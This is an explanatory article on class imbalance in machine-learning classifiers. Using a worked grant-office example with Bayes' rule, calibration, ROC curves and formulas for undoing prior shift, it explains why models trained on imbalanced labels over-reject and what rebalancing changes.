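# Rebalancing training labels in classifiers: correcting the acceptance rate and accuracy on individual cases

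## What are class imbalance, a training prior and a learned bias?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent card payments, and medical researchers use them to find people at risk of a disease. The model learns from examples that each carry a label, which is the answer somebody recorded, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate". In both fields one label is much more common than the other, because most payments are legitimate and most patients in the data are healthy. Researchers call this class imbalance. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) describes a common complaint that a standard classifier, applied to such data without adjustment, predicts the common class nearly every time. The usual remedy is to even out the labels the model learns from. This changes how many cases the model accepts, but does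 not necessarily make it accept the right ones.

Suppose a grant office accepted 300 of 1,000 past applications and rejected the other 700. It trains a classifier on those decisions and runs it on 1,000 new applications that are as strong as the old ones, so 300 of them deserve a grant. The classifier accepts 171 and rejects 829, a rejection rate of 83% compared with the office's 70%.

The grant office is a made-up example, but the same pattern occurs in practice. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether machine learning conferences would accept a paper. When they trained on accepted and rejected papers in their natural proportions, the models predicted rejection too often.

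### Scores, thresholds and three different percentages

A classifier of this kind first gives each case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles past acceptances. It then turns the score into a predicted probability that the case belongs among the acceptances. The model accepts the case if that probability is at or above the decision threshold. The threshold is often 50%, but Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses that a person chooses it and that training does not set it.

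The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. At that threshold, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one.

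The grant office's classifier uses a single score and a threshold of 50%. The scores of applications that deserve a grant follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). The scores of the others follow a bell curve of the same width, centred one standard deviation lower. The curves overlap heavily, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

Three percentages are easy to mix up. The base rate is the true share of a population that belongs to a class, here the 30% of applications that deserve a grant. The training prior is the share of each label in the training data, after any resampling or weighting. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases that the model accepts, here 17%.

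The office trained its classifier on the files as they stood, so its training prior for acceptance equals the base rate of 30%. If it had first deleted 400 of the 700 rejections at random, it would have trained the model on 300 acceptances and 300 rejections. The training prior would have been 50%, while the base rate among applicants stayed at 30%. Rebalancing means changing the training prior, usually towards equal classes. An analyst can drop examples of the common class, repeat or synthesise examples of the rare one, or give the rare examples more weight in training.

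### Counting the errors

A classifier that accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A false accept is a case that the model accepts and should have rejected. A false reject is the opposite mistake. For the 1,000 new applications, the counts are these:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves acceptance | 109 (true accepts) | 191 (false rejects) | 300 |
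| Deserves rejection | 62 (false accepts) | 638 (true rejects) | 700 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

These counts assume that the classifier calculates every probability correctly from the score and the 30% base rate. Xia and Klusowski give a formula for the share of deserving cases that such a classifier misses. With the office's numbers, that share is 64%, or 191 of the 300.

All the common measures of classification come from this table:

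- accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: (109 + 638) / 1,000 = 74.7%;
- accept recall is the share of truly acceptable cases that the model accepts: 109 / 300 = 36.3%;
- reject recall is the share of truly unacceptable cases that it rejects: 638 / 700 = 91.1%;
- precision is the share of accepted cases that deserved it: 109 / 171 = 63.7%;
- balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls: (36.3% + 91.1%) / 2 = 63.7%;
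- the acceptance rate is 171 / 1,000 = 17.1%.

Precision and balanced accuracy have the same value here by coincidence. Medical writers usually call accept recall sensitivity and reject recall specificity, with the illness as the class to detect.

### Why accuracy misleads

The trained classifier has an accuracy of 74.7%. A rule that rejects every application scores 70%, because it is right about all 700 undeserving ones. The classifier correctly accepts 109 applications and wrongly accepts 62, so it makes only 47 more correct decisions than the rule, a gain of less than five percentage points.

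A classifier is sometimes no more accurate than a model that always predicts the common class. In a teaching example from Google, a classifier examines 100 tumours, of which 9 are malignant, and gets 91 right, but it finds only 1 of the 9 malignant tumours. A model that called every tumour benign would also get 91 right. People call this the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as the classes become more unequal, because always predicting the common class is then right more often.

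Accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by class size. In the grant example that is 0.3 × 36.3% + 0.7 × 91.1% = 74.7%. A model can therefore do badly on the smaller class and lose little accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives both recalls the same weight, so the always-reject rule, with an accept recall of zero and a reject recall of 100%, scores 50%, the same as coin-flipping.

*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, considers balanced accuracy unsuitable when the imbalance is extreme. If the rare class has only 10 cases, changing one decision in that class moves its recall by 10 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 5. Balanced accuracy also gives the two recalls equal weight, which is a judgement about what matters. Van Calster and colleagues make this point about the Youden index, which is the sum of the two recalls minus one and so ranks models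 exactly as balanced accuracy does. Choosing a threshold to maximise the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they think is almost never right in medicine.

### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

The measures above all depend on the threshold. Two others use the scores and probabilities directly. The first is discrimination, which is how well the scores separate the classes. Its standard measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate the classes perfectly. The grant classifier has an AUC of about 0.76.

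A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among cases it gives a 20% chance of deserving acceptance, about 20% do. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

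A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the hospital data that Van Calster and colleagues used. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would be the same. But the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery, even for a woman at extremely high risk.

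Even a well-calibrated classifier may not have a sensible acceptance rate. The grant classifier is perfectly calibrated and its predicted probabilities average 30%, but only 17% of applications reach the 50% threshold.

### Three problems that share the name bias

The word "bias" has several meanings in machine learning. One entry in Google's glossary covers prejudice and systematic errors in sampling or reporting, and another covers the bias term, the constant in a model's equation. Discussions of rebalancing conflate three other problems, each of which can make a model reject too many people.

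One kind of learned bias exaggerates a true base rate. Rejection is the right answer for 70% of the grant applications, but the model rejects 83%. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) uses the term bias amplification for predictions that are skewed relative to the true class mix. People who propose rebalancing usually have this bias in mind. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) had already described a version of it for gender, in which models trained on skewed data made even more skewed predictions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* found that the problem can also arise from the way a model uses its input features, so it can occur even when the classes are equal in size.

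A training sample can also have different class proportions from the population where people use the model. The labels may be accurate and the model may reproduce their proportions, but those proportions are wrong for that population. Medical researchers often build such samples deliberately. As *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains, a case-control study includes a far higher proportion of patients with a rare disease than the general population does, and resampling a dataset to even out its classes has the same effect.

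Labels may be wrong, or may record something other than what the user cares about. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of arrests used as a proxy for crimes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a health system that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. It notes that ordinary validation cannot catch such an error because it checks only how well the model predicts the proxy. When the proxy fits some groups worse than others, the model makes more mistakes about those groups.

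Rebalancing changes the class mix, which can be identical in all three situations. For example, three grant offices could each have 300 acceptances and 700 rejections on file. The first decided every case correctly, and its future applicants will be similar. The second also decided every case correctly, but it is about to open a programme where half the applicants deserve a grant. The third wrongly rejected 200 applicants, so 500 of its 1,000 applicants deserved a grant.

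If each office keeps its acceptances and a random 300 of its rejections, all three end up with the same 50% training prior. That matches the second office's new programme but not the first office's applicants, of whom 30% deserve a grant. In the third office the new prior happens to equal the true base rate, but about 86 of the 300 remaining rejections are still mistakes, and the model will learn from them. An analyst could not tell from the label counts which office the files came from.

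### Label shift

The second office faces label shift, a change in base rates between training and use while the cases within each class look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of doctors who train a model on chest X-rays from a period when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The following January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it. The true rate is probably above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to call doubtful cases healthy.

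Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed model's recall on each class stays the same, but its acceptance rate, precision and accuracy can change. If the grant office's classifier were used unchanged in the new programme, where 500 of 1,000 applicants deserve a grant, it would accept 36.3% of those 500 and 8.9% of the rest, about 226 people in total. Its acceptance rate would rise only from 17% to 23% while the base rate rose from 30% to 50%. Precision would rise from 64% to 80%, and accuracy would fall from 75% to 64%.

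Rebalancing deliberately creates a label shift, because the model learns from one class mix and is then used on another. Xia and Klusowski treat the whole problem as label shift, where the analyst has data with unequal classes and wants a classifier that would do well if the classes were equal.

The condition that cases within each class look the same is hard to meet. It fails when the chance that a case enters the data depends on its features as well as its class. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) examines this situation. For example, clinics in some districts may miss more cases of a disease than clinics elsewhere. The patients recorded as ill then no longer resemble ill people in general, and adjusting the overall share of ill and healthy patients cannot fix that.

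## Why does a model trained on imbalanced labels reject too often?

The grant office's classifier rejects 83% of applications when only 70% deserve rejection, yet no other way of using the same score would get more decisions right. It rejects too many because the base rate is low (only 30% of applications deserve acceptance) and the evidence about each application is weak. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence, shows how these two factors combine.

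### How the prior raises the bar

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7. For an application with a given score, the rule is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds, here 3/7, are the odds that an application deserves a grant before anyone looks at its score. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of that score among deserving applications divided by its frequency among undeserving ones. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the score into account.

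With a threshold of 50%, the office accepts an application when its posterior odds are at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 7/3, or about 2.33. The office therefore rejects an application whose score is twice as common among deserving applications as among undeserving ones.

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) calls it a famous result that this threshold maximises accuracy. For example, if 100 applications each have a 41% chance of deserving a grant, accepting them all gives about 41 correct decisions, while rejecting them all gives about 59. The Bayes classifier applies this threshold to the true probabilities.

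### The grant example, step by step

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for undeserving applications and on 1 for deserving ones. Dividing the deserving curve by the undeserving curve gives a likelihood ratio of e^(s − 0.5) at score s. The ratio is 1 at a score of 0.5, halfway between the two centres, where the score is equally likely for both kinds of application.

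The office accepts when e^(s − 0.5) × 3/7 is at least 1. Solving for s gives 0.5 + ln(7/3), which is 0.5 + 0.847 = 1.347. The counts follow from that cut-off:

- It lies 0.347 standard deviations above the centre of the deserving group. About 36.4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the office accepts 109 of the 300 deserving applications and rejects 191.
- It lies 1.347 standard deviations above the centre of the undeserving group. About 8.9% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the office accepts 62 of the 700 undeserving applications and rejects 638.

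These are the 171 acceptances and the 74.7% accuracy counted earlier.

The cut-off is higher than the average score of a deserving application, so the office turns down a typical deserving applicant. Among the 1,000 applications, about 29 have scores between 0.95 and 1.05. Roughly 12 of them deserve a grant and 17 do not, because the undeserving group is much larger. An application with a score of 1 has a 41% chance of deserving a grant, so rejecting it is more likely to be correct.

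The office could lower the cut-off until it accepted 300 applications. Each added application would more likely be undeserving than deserving, and accuracy would fall to about 73.1%.

### Why weak evidence matters

For two bell curves of equal width, Xia and Klusowski's formula for the share of deserving cases that the Bayes classifier rejects is:

share rejected = Φ(−d/2 + ln(R)/d)

Here d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, R is the number of undeserving cases for each deserving one, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. For the office, d is 1 and R is 7/3, so the share of deserving cases rejected is Φ(−0.5 + 0.847) = Φ(0.347), or 63.6%. If the classes were equal in size, as they are after full rebalancing, ln(R) would be zero and only the overlap between the curves would cause errors.

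The formula divides the imbalance by d, so the imbalance matters less as the evidence improves. In the table, the base rate stays at 30% while the two centres move apart.

| Distance between centres | AUC | Deserving cases accepted (of 300) | Undeserving cases accepted (of 700) | Total accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22 | 18 | 40 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 109 | 62 | 171 | 74.7% |
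| 2 | 0.92 | 215 | 54 | 269 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 266 | 26 | 292 | 94.0% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 289 | 9 | 298 | 98.0% |

Every row has the same label imbalance, but the classifier accepts 40 cases in the first row and 298 in the last, so imbalance alone does not make a classifier reject too often.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* derives a formula for the excess on the same kind of data, and the result depends only on the base rate and the distance between the classes. For the grant office, the formula gives 12.8 percentage points, the gap between 70% and 83%. It gives zero when the classes are equally common. If the more common class makes up 75% of cases and the class centres are only half a standard deviation apart, the classifier predicts the more common class almost every time.

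The paper compares this pattern with four public datasets, using a simple model that assumes features are independent and follow bell curves. On a diabetes dataset where 66% of cases had the more common label, the model predicted that label 8 percentage points too often, close to the formula's figure of about 9. On a drug-use dataset where 78% of cases had the more common label, the excess was 12 points, while the formula gives about 16. The drug-use model was right 75.6% of the time, but always predicting the more common label would have been right 78% of the time, so the excess can't be justified as necessary for the best possible accuracy.

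If the features carry no information, every case gets the base rate as its probability. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that picking the likelier label then assigns every case to the more common class. For the grant office, that would mean 1,000 rejections. The paper also proves that, for a calibrated model, the excess is at most the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome of 0 or 1.

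Over-rejection is common but not inevitable. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applications each had a 60% chance of deserving a grant and the other 600 each had a 10% chance. The base rate would still be 30%, since 240 + 60 = 300, but the Bayes classifier would accept 400. The number it accepts depends on how many cases have a probability above 50%. When positive cases are rare and the features are weak, most uncertain cases fall below 50%.

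### The probabilities add up but the decisions do not

Logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers, usually does not underestimate probabilities on its training data, although underestimated probabilities are a common explanation for over-rejection.

Logistic regression adds up the features, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a constant called the intercept. It turns the total z into a probability of "accept", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training searches for the coefficients with the smallest log loss, a penalty of −ln(p) for each case labelled "accept" and −ln(1 − p) for each case labelled "reject".

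Write y = 1 for an acceptance and y = 0 for a rejection. For a single case, the slope of the penalty with respect to z is p − y. The intercept is part of every case's total, so the slope of the whole loss with respect to the intercept is the sum of p − y over all cases. At the minimum that slope is zero, which gives:

sum of predicted probabilities = number of acceptances in the training data

If the office has 300 acceptances among 1,000 files, the model's probabilities must add up to 300 and average 30%. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) discusses this result for insurance, where the fitted prices add up to the total of the claims used to fit them. The result comes from the fitting procedure, so it holds even when the model describes the data badly. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that it holds within each category of any categorical feature in the model.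 If the office included a yes/no feature for first-time applicants, the probabilities for first-time applicants would add up to the number of them it had accepted.

The result applies to the training data and not automatically to new cases. It generally fails if the analyst replaces the logistic curve with another one and still uses log loss. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine learning library scikit-learn, states the result for logistic regression without a penalty on large coefficients.

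The acceptance rate can still be well below the base rate, because a threshold rounds every probability to 0 or 1. The 171 applications that the grant classifier accepts have an average probability of 64% and account for 109 deserving cases. The 829 that it rejects average 23% and account for the other 191. Rounding the accepted group up to 1 adds 62 acceptances and rounding the rejected group down to 0 removes 191, so the classifier accepts 129 fewer applications than the 300 that deserve it.

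In an extreme example, Probabl's tutorial *Imbalanced classification* simulates a million cases, of which 2.4963% are positive, and fits a logistic regression that recovers the true coefficients. The average predicted probability is 2.4969%, but at a threshold of 50% the model finds almost none of the 24,963 positive cases. According to the tutorial, this happens because positives are rare and the features explain little of the variation.

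The same gap appears in real text. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used a neural classifier to count how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to values such as security or achievement. Experts had labelled the 14,569 test sentences. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier found 39% fewer appeals than the experts. Adding up its raw probabilities gave 14% too many, even though its expected calibration error was only 0.012. Appeals to these values are rare, so small errors in the same direction add up to a noticeable error in the total. After recalibration on separate labelled data, the total matched the experts' count.

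One way to get the right number of acceptances is to accept each case at random, with a chance equal to its predicted probability. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) points out that drawing labels this way keeps their proportions as accurate as the model's probabilities, while always choosing the more likely label may not. In the grant office, this method would accept about 300 applications, but only about 129 of them would deserve it. Its accuracy would be about 66%, lower than if the office rejected every application.

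### When over-rejection is right and when it is a fault

Rejecting more often than the base rate is correct when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the training prior matches the base rate where people use the model, and the probabilities are as good as the evidence allows. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* calls the excess rejections unavoidable in this situation, because any change that removes them lowers accuracy. A low accept recall, like the grant classifier's, therefore does not prove that training went wrong.

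If a false reject is worse than a false accept, a 50% threshold is too high even if the probabilities are accurate. If the base rate has risen since training, as in the grant office's new programme, the model's prior odds are too low, so it needs too much evidence to accept a case.

The model's probabilities can also be less accurate than the evidence allows, often because there is too little data. Probabl advises checking how many rare cases there are as well as their share. It warns that an analyst with fewer than 1,000 rare cases should expect unstable estimates and severe overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. When the tutorial refits its model on 10,000 simulated cases, which would contain about 250 positives, the coefficients are visibly off.

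Overfitting does more harm to the rare class. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) studied linear classifiers with about as many features as training cases. One simulation had 10,000 cases and 4,000 features, and 15% of the cases belonged to the rare class. With so many features, the classifier could separate the training cases perfectly, but the two classes overlapped on new cases. The classifier had learned a partly wrong direction, so the centres of the two score distributions were closer together than they could have been. The rare class's scores were also closer to the cut-off than the common class's, so a larger share of rare cases fell on the wrong side. They found the same pattern in gene-expression data, photographs and film reviews.

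This kind of over-rejection is partly avoidable, because a better estimate of the direction would separate the classes further. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* traced another avoidable bias to a model's input features. Logistic regression trained step by step on little data tends to give too much weight to weak features. If more of those features point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often. This bias shrinks as the training set grows. Removing selected features also reduces it, and did not harm accuracy across the paper's experiments. In an image classifier trained to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive", it eliminated 95% of the bias.

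An analyst can look for such faults by comparing the model's probabilities with outcomes on fresh labelled cases. If about 23% of the grant office's rejected applications turn out to deserve a grant, as the model predicted, the probabilities are right on average and the rejections reflect weak evidence. If 40% do, the probabilities are too low. This check cannot show whether a better model would have distinguished deserving applications from undeserving ones more accurately.

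Some large neural networks may not follow the Bayes rule. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) studied networks that fit every training label, even the noisy ones. It conjectured that their decisions on new cases have roughly the same distribution as the true labels, much as in the lottery. If the grant office trained such a network and the conjecture held exactly, the network would accept close to 300 applications, with the lottery's accuracy of about 66%. The linear classifiers that Lyu and colleagues studied also fit every training label but still favoured the common class, so perfect training accuracy alone is not enough to predict which way a model will err.

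## What does rebalancing the training labels change?

The grant office can make its classifier accept more applications without any new information about them. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of acceptances and rejections instead of 300 and 700, it accepts 423 of the 1,000 new applications instead of 171. Rebalancing multiplies every application's odds of acceptance by the same number, and most of its other effects follow from that.

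### Four ways to even out the labels

Random oversampling repeats examples of the rarer class. The office would draw 400 times at random from its 300 acceptances, putting each one back before the next draw, and add the copies to its files. The model would train on 700 acceptances and 700 rejections, but only 300 of the acceptances would be distinct applications.

Random undersampling deletes examples of the more common class until both classes are the same size, so the office would keep 300 of its 700 rejections and lose the data from the rest. *Multi-Method Machine Learning Classification of Astronomical Sources with Rubin Data Previews* (2026) uses undersampling by default. In its smaller dataset, only 899 training objects belonged to the rarer class, so undersampling cut the training set from 9,905 objects to 1,798.

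Class weights change the penalty for errors without changing the files. A weight of w multiplies the log loss on each acceptance by w, so with w = 7/3 the 300 acceptances count as much as 700 rejections. The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn weights each class in inverse proportion to its size. For the office, it would give acceptances a weight of 1.67 and rejections 0.71, again a ratio of 7/3.

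SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates artificial examples of the rarer class. The algorithm picks an accepted application, finds the accepted applications most similar to it, chooses one of those at random and places a new example at a random point on the line between the two. Suppose one accepted applicant has 10 publications and asked for £20,000, and a similar one has 14 and asked for £30,000. A point a quarter of the way from the first to the second is an artificial applicant with 11 publications who asked for £22,500. The office would create 400 examples this way.

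If a class is small and varied, even its most similar members may be far apart, and examples invented between them may be unrealistic. *Multiwavelength Classification of Chandra Sources in Omega Centauri* (2026) describes this problem for X-ray sources in a star cluster. For any class with fewer than 50 sources, its software first makes four variants of each real source by varying the measurements within their known uncertainty, then applies SMOTE.

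The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Xia and Klusowski prove upper limits on the error of models trained after oversampling, and the limit for SMOTE has an extra term of order (1/n)^(1/m), where n is the number of rare examples and m the number of features. With 300 acceptances, that term is about 0.06 for two features and 0.75 for twenty. A higher upper limit does not show that SMOTE does worse on any particular dataset, but plain random oversampling also did better in their experiments.

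### The shift in the odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an application deserves a grant are its likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Copying or deleting examples at random within a class does not change how scores are distributed in that class, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Rebalancing raises the prior odds from 3/7 to 1, which multiplies every application's odds by 7/3.

Class weights lead to the same result by a different route. Take all the applications with one particular score, and let p be the share of them that deserve a grant. The model gives them all the same probability q, and their average weighted loss is:

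−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when w × p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q). Rearranging gives:

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The odds are multiplied by w, so the log-odds rise by ln(w). For the office, the rise is ln(7/3), or about 0.847. In a logistic regression, the whole shift goes into the intercept, and the feature coefficients stay the same apart from estimation error. SMOTE gives only approximately the same shift, because its synthetic examples don't exactly follow the distribution of the real ones.

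Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, write the shift in terms of probabilities. If the analyst keeps each case of the commoner class with probability β, then:

q = p / (p + β × (1 − p))

Here β is 3/7, the inverse of the weight. The rebalanced model gives a probability of 21% to an application with a 10% chance of deserving a grant, 50% to one with a 30% chance, and 78% to one with a 60% chance. The probability rises most, by about 21 percentage points, for applications with a chance near 40%, and hardly at all for those near 0% or 100%.

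The derivation assumes that the chance of keeping a case depends only on its label. If the office deleted mainly the worst rejections, the remaining ones would be stronger on average than rejected applications as a whole. The derivation also assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible weighted loss without fitting the training labels perfectly, an assumption that does not hold for some very large networks.

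### What the office gains and loses

The rebalanced model still accepts at a threshold of 50%, but it assigns a 50% chance to applications whose true chance is 30%, so it makes the same decisions as the original model with a threshold of 30%. On the score scale, the cut-off falls from 1.347 to 0.5, the midpoint between the two groups.

| | Original model | Rebalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving applications accepted (of 300) | 109 | 207 |
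| Undeserving applications accepted (of 700) | 62 | 216 |
| Total accepted | 171 | 423 |
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 69.1% |
| Precision | 63.7% | 48.9% |

After rebalancing, the office accepts 252 more applications, all with a true chance of deserving a grant between 30% and 50%. Of these, 98 deserve a grant and 154 do not. Accuracy falls below the 70% that the office would get by rejecting every application, while balanced accuracy rises by more than five points.

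Whether this is an improvement depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold from those harms. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is:

threshold = cost of a false accept / (cost of a false accept + cost of a false reject)

A threshold of 30% is therefore right if a false reject is 7/3 times as bad as a false accept. If a false accept counts as 1 unit of harm, the total harm is about 508 for the original model and 433 for the rebalanced model. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the totals are 253 and 309, and the office should not rebalance. An analyst who balances the classes without considering harms has in effect assumed that the ratio of harms equals the class ratio, which may be unrelated to the actual harms.

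Elkan also proves a formula for the amount of rebalancing needed to reach a chosen threshold. To make a model with a threshold of 50% decide as if its threshold were t, the analyst multiplies the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 30%, the multiplier is 3/7, so the office would keep 300 of its 700 rejections. If the office thought a false reject was nine times as bad as a false accept, it would want a threshold of 10% and would keep 78.

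Some researchers want the opposite trade-off. *Identifying group galaxies merging with massive clusters using machine learning* (2026) used three classes in a ratio of 12:9:1 and focused mainly on the rarest. The study tried class weights, oversampling, undersampling and adjusted thresholds, but kept the original imbalanced data because the priority was that galaxies assigned to the rare class actually belonged to it.

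### Why the ranking stays the same

Multiplying every application's odds by 7/3 cannot change their ranking, so the AUC stays at about 0.76. Rebalancing moves the office to a different point on the same curve of accept recall against false accepts, which it could also reach by lowering the threshold.

Probabl's *Miscalibration caused by data points reweighting* shows this on 50,000 simulated cases with a rare positive class. Balanced class weights raised a logistic regression's recall on the rare class from 44% to 71%, but precision fell from 96% to 7%. The test set had 670 positives, so the original model flagged about 300 cases and the weighted one about 7,000. The two models had the same ROC curve, and lowering the original model's threshold to 10% moved its decision boundary in a similar way.

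Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, also found that, on one problem, resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on a single ROC curve.

The order of cases stays exactly the same only if the probabilities are exact. In practice, the analyst fits a second model to different data, and its estimation errors differ from the first model's. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that undersampling discards data, which makes the estimates noisier, but also spreads out low probabilities, which makes noise less likely to put two cases in the wrong order. For β = 3/7, it spreads out probabilities below about 40% and squeezes together those above.

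They tested the idea on simulated data in which 5% of cases were positive, with training sets of 1,000. For the 89% of test cases where their formula predicted a benefit, full undersampling raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. In a second simulation, where 25% of cases were positive, the formula predicted a benefit for fewer cases. The gain therefore depends on the problem. Applying the odds formula to the original model's outputs cannot produce it, because that leaves their order unchanged.

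Heavy weights can also make a model learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, weighting the disease 99 to 1. They also trained networks without weights, then adjusted the predictions to reflect the same 99 to 1 preference. The networks trained without weights did better even on the weighted loss, in every run and at every stage of training. They argue that the weights push all the predictions up, which leaves less to gain from telling sick patients apart from healthy ones. An image-classification experiment gave the same result.

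Rebalancing changes very little about what some simpler models learn. Elkan notes that a Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class sizes changes only the prior probability of each class. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. The class mix only slightly affects which questions the algorithm chooses, and under one criterion for choosing them it has no effect. The class mix matters much more when the algorithm prunes the tree by cutting back branches that do not seem to reduce errors. If one class is very rare, a standard algorithm, C4.5, often prunes away the whole tree and predicts the common class for every case.

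### No standard training prior gives the right acceptance rate

The original model's acceptance rate was 13 points below the base rate, and full balancing raised it to 12 points above.

The rebalanced model overshoots because its false accepts outnumber its false rejects. With two bell curves of equal width, it has the same recall on both classes, here 69.1%, so it wrongly accepts 30.9% of undeserving applications and wrongly rejects 30.9% of deserving ones. The undeserving group is larger, at 70% of applications, so the acceptance rate is too high by 30.9% × (70% − 30%), or about 12 percentage points. The overshoot disappears only if the curves do not overlap or the classes are equal in size.

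The office can also rebalance partly or go beyond equal numbers. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives a formula for the cut-off, which in this example is 0.5 + ln((1 − prior) / prior). Every row of the table applies it to the same 1,000 applications, 300 of which deserve a grant. The accuracies are calculated from unrounded counts.

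| Training prior for acceptance | Deserving accepted (of 300) | Undeserving accepted (of 700) | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 21 | 8% | 73.6% |
| 30% (natural) | 109 | 62 | 17% | 74.7% |
| 41% | 166 | 136 | 30% | 73.1% |
| 50% (equal) | 207 | 216 | 42% | 69.1% |
| 60% | 245 | 324 | 57% | 62.2% |
| 70% | 273 | 445 | 72% | 52.8% |

A training prior of about 41% makes the classifier's acceptance rate match the base rate, but 136 of the 302 applications it accepts do not deserve a grant. The office could reach that prior by keeping only 432 of its 700 rejections in the training data, or by giving each acceptance a weight of 1.62.

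The 41% applies only to this classifier. The matching prior would be about 45% if the centres of the two curves were half a standard deviation apart, and about 36% if they were two standard deviations apart. Less rebalancing is needed when the evidence separates the classes better. An analyst therefore has to find the matching prior by trial on data with the natural class mix, which is more work than moving the threshold of one trained model.

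A balanced test set hides the fact that the rebalanced model accepts too many applications. On 300 deserving and 300 undeserving applications, the model accepts 207 of the deserving and 93 of the undeserving. That is exactly half of the total, so its acceptance rate looks correct. Its precision is 69% on this test set but 49% among real applicants.

The gap can be much larger when one class is very rare. *Quasar and galaxy classification in Gaia Data Release 2* (2019) considers a classifier trained for equal classes, with 90% precision and 90% recall on a balanced test set. Suppose the other class is 100 times as common in the real data. For every 100 objects of the rare class, the classifier would find 90 and mislabel 1,000 objects of the common class as rare, so its precision would be about 8%.

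Astronomers often run into this because many of the objects they search for are rare. Lake et al. (2022) show in *An Exploration of How Training Set Composition Bias in Machine Learning Affects* that the two usual ways to keep a model from missing a rare class, weighting it more heavily and training on nearly equal numbers from each class, can make the model assign too many objects to it.

A change in the class mix harms a good classifier less than a weak one. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) fixed recall for quasars at 90% and calculated precision for three assumed mixes. Precision was 99.5% when quasars made up about 16% of the mix, 97.7% at 5% and 96.2% at 3%.

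### Undoing the shift

Since the shift is a known multiplication of the odds, an analyst can reverse it after training. For a model trained after keeping a share β of the commoner class, the original probability is:

p = β × q / (1 − q + β × q)

For the office, an output of 50% becomes (3/7 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 3/7 × 0.5), which is 30%. If the office corrects all its outputs this way and keeps a threshold of 50%, it accepts the original 171 applications again.

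A more general version works for any two priors. Let π be the training prior for acceptance and π′ the base rate where people will use the model. The corrected probability is:

p = q × (π′/π) / [q × (π′/π) + (1 − q) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

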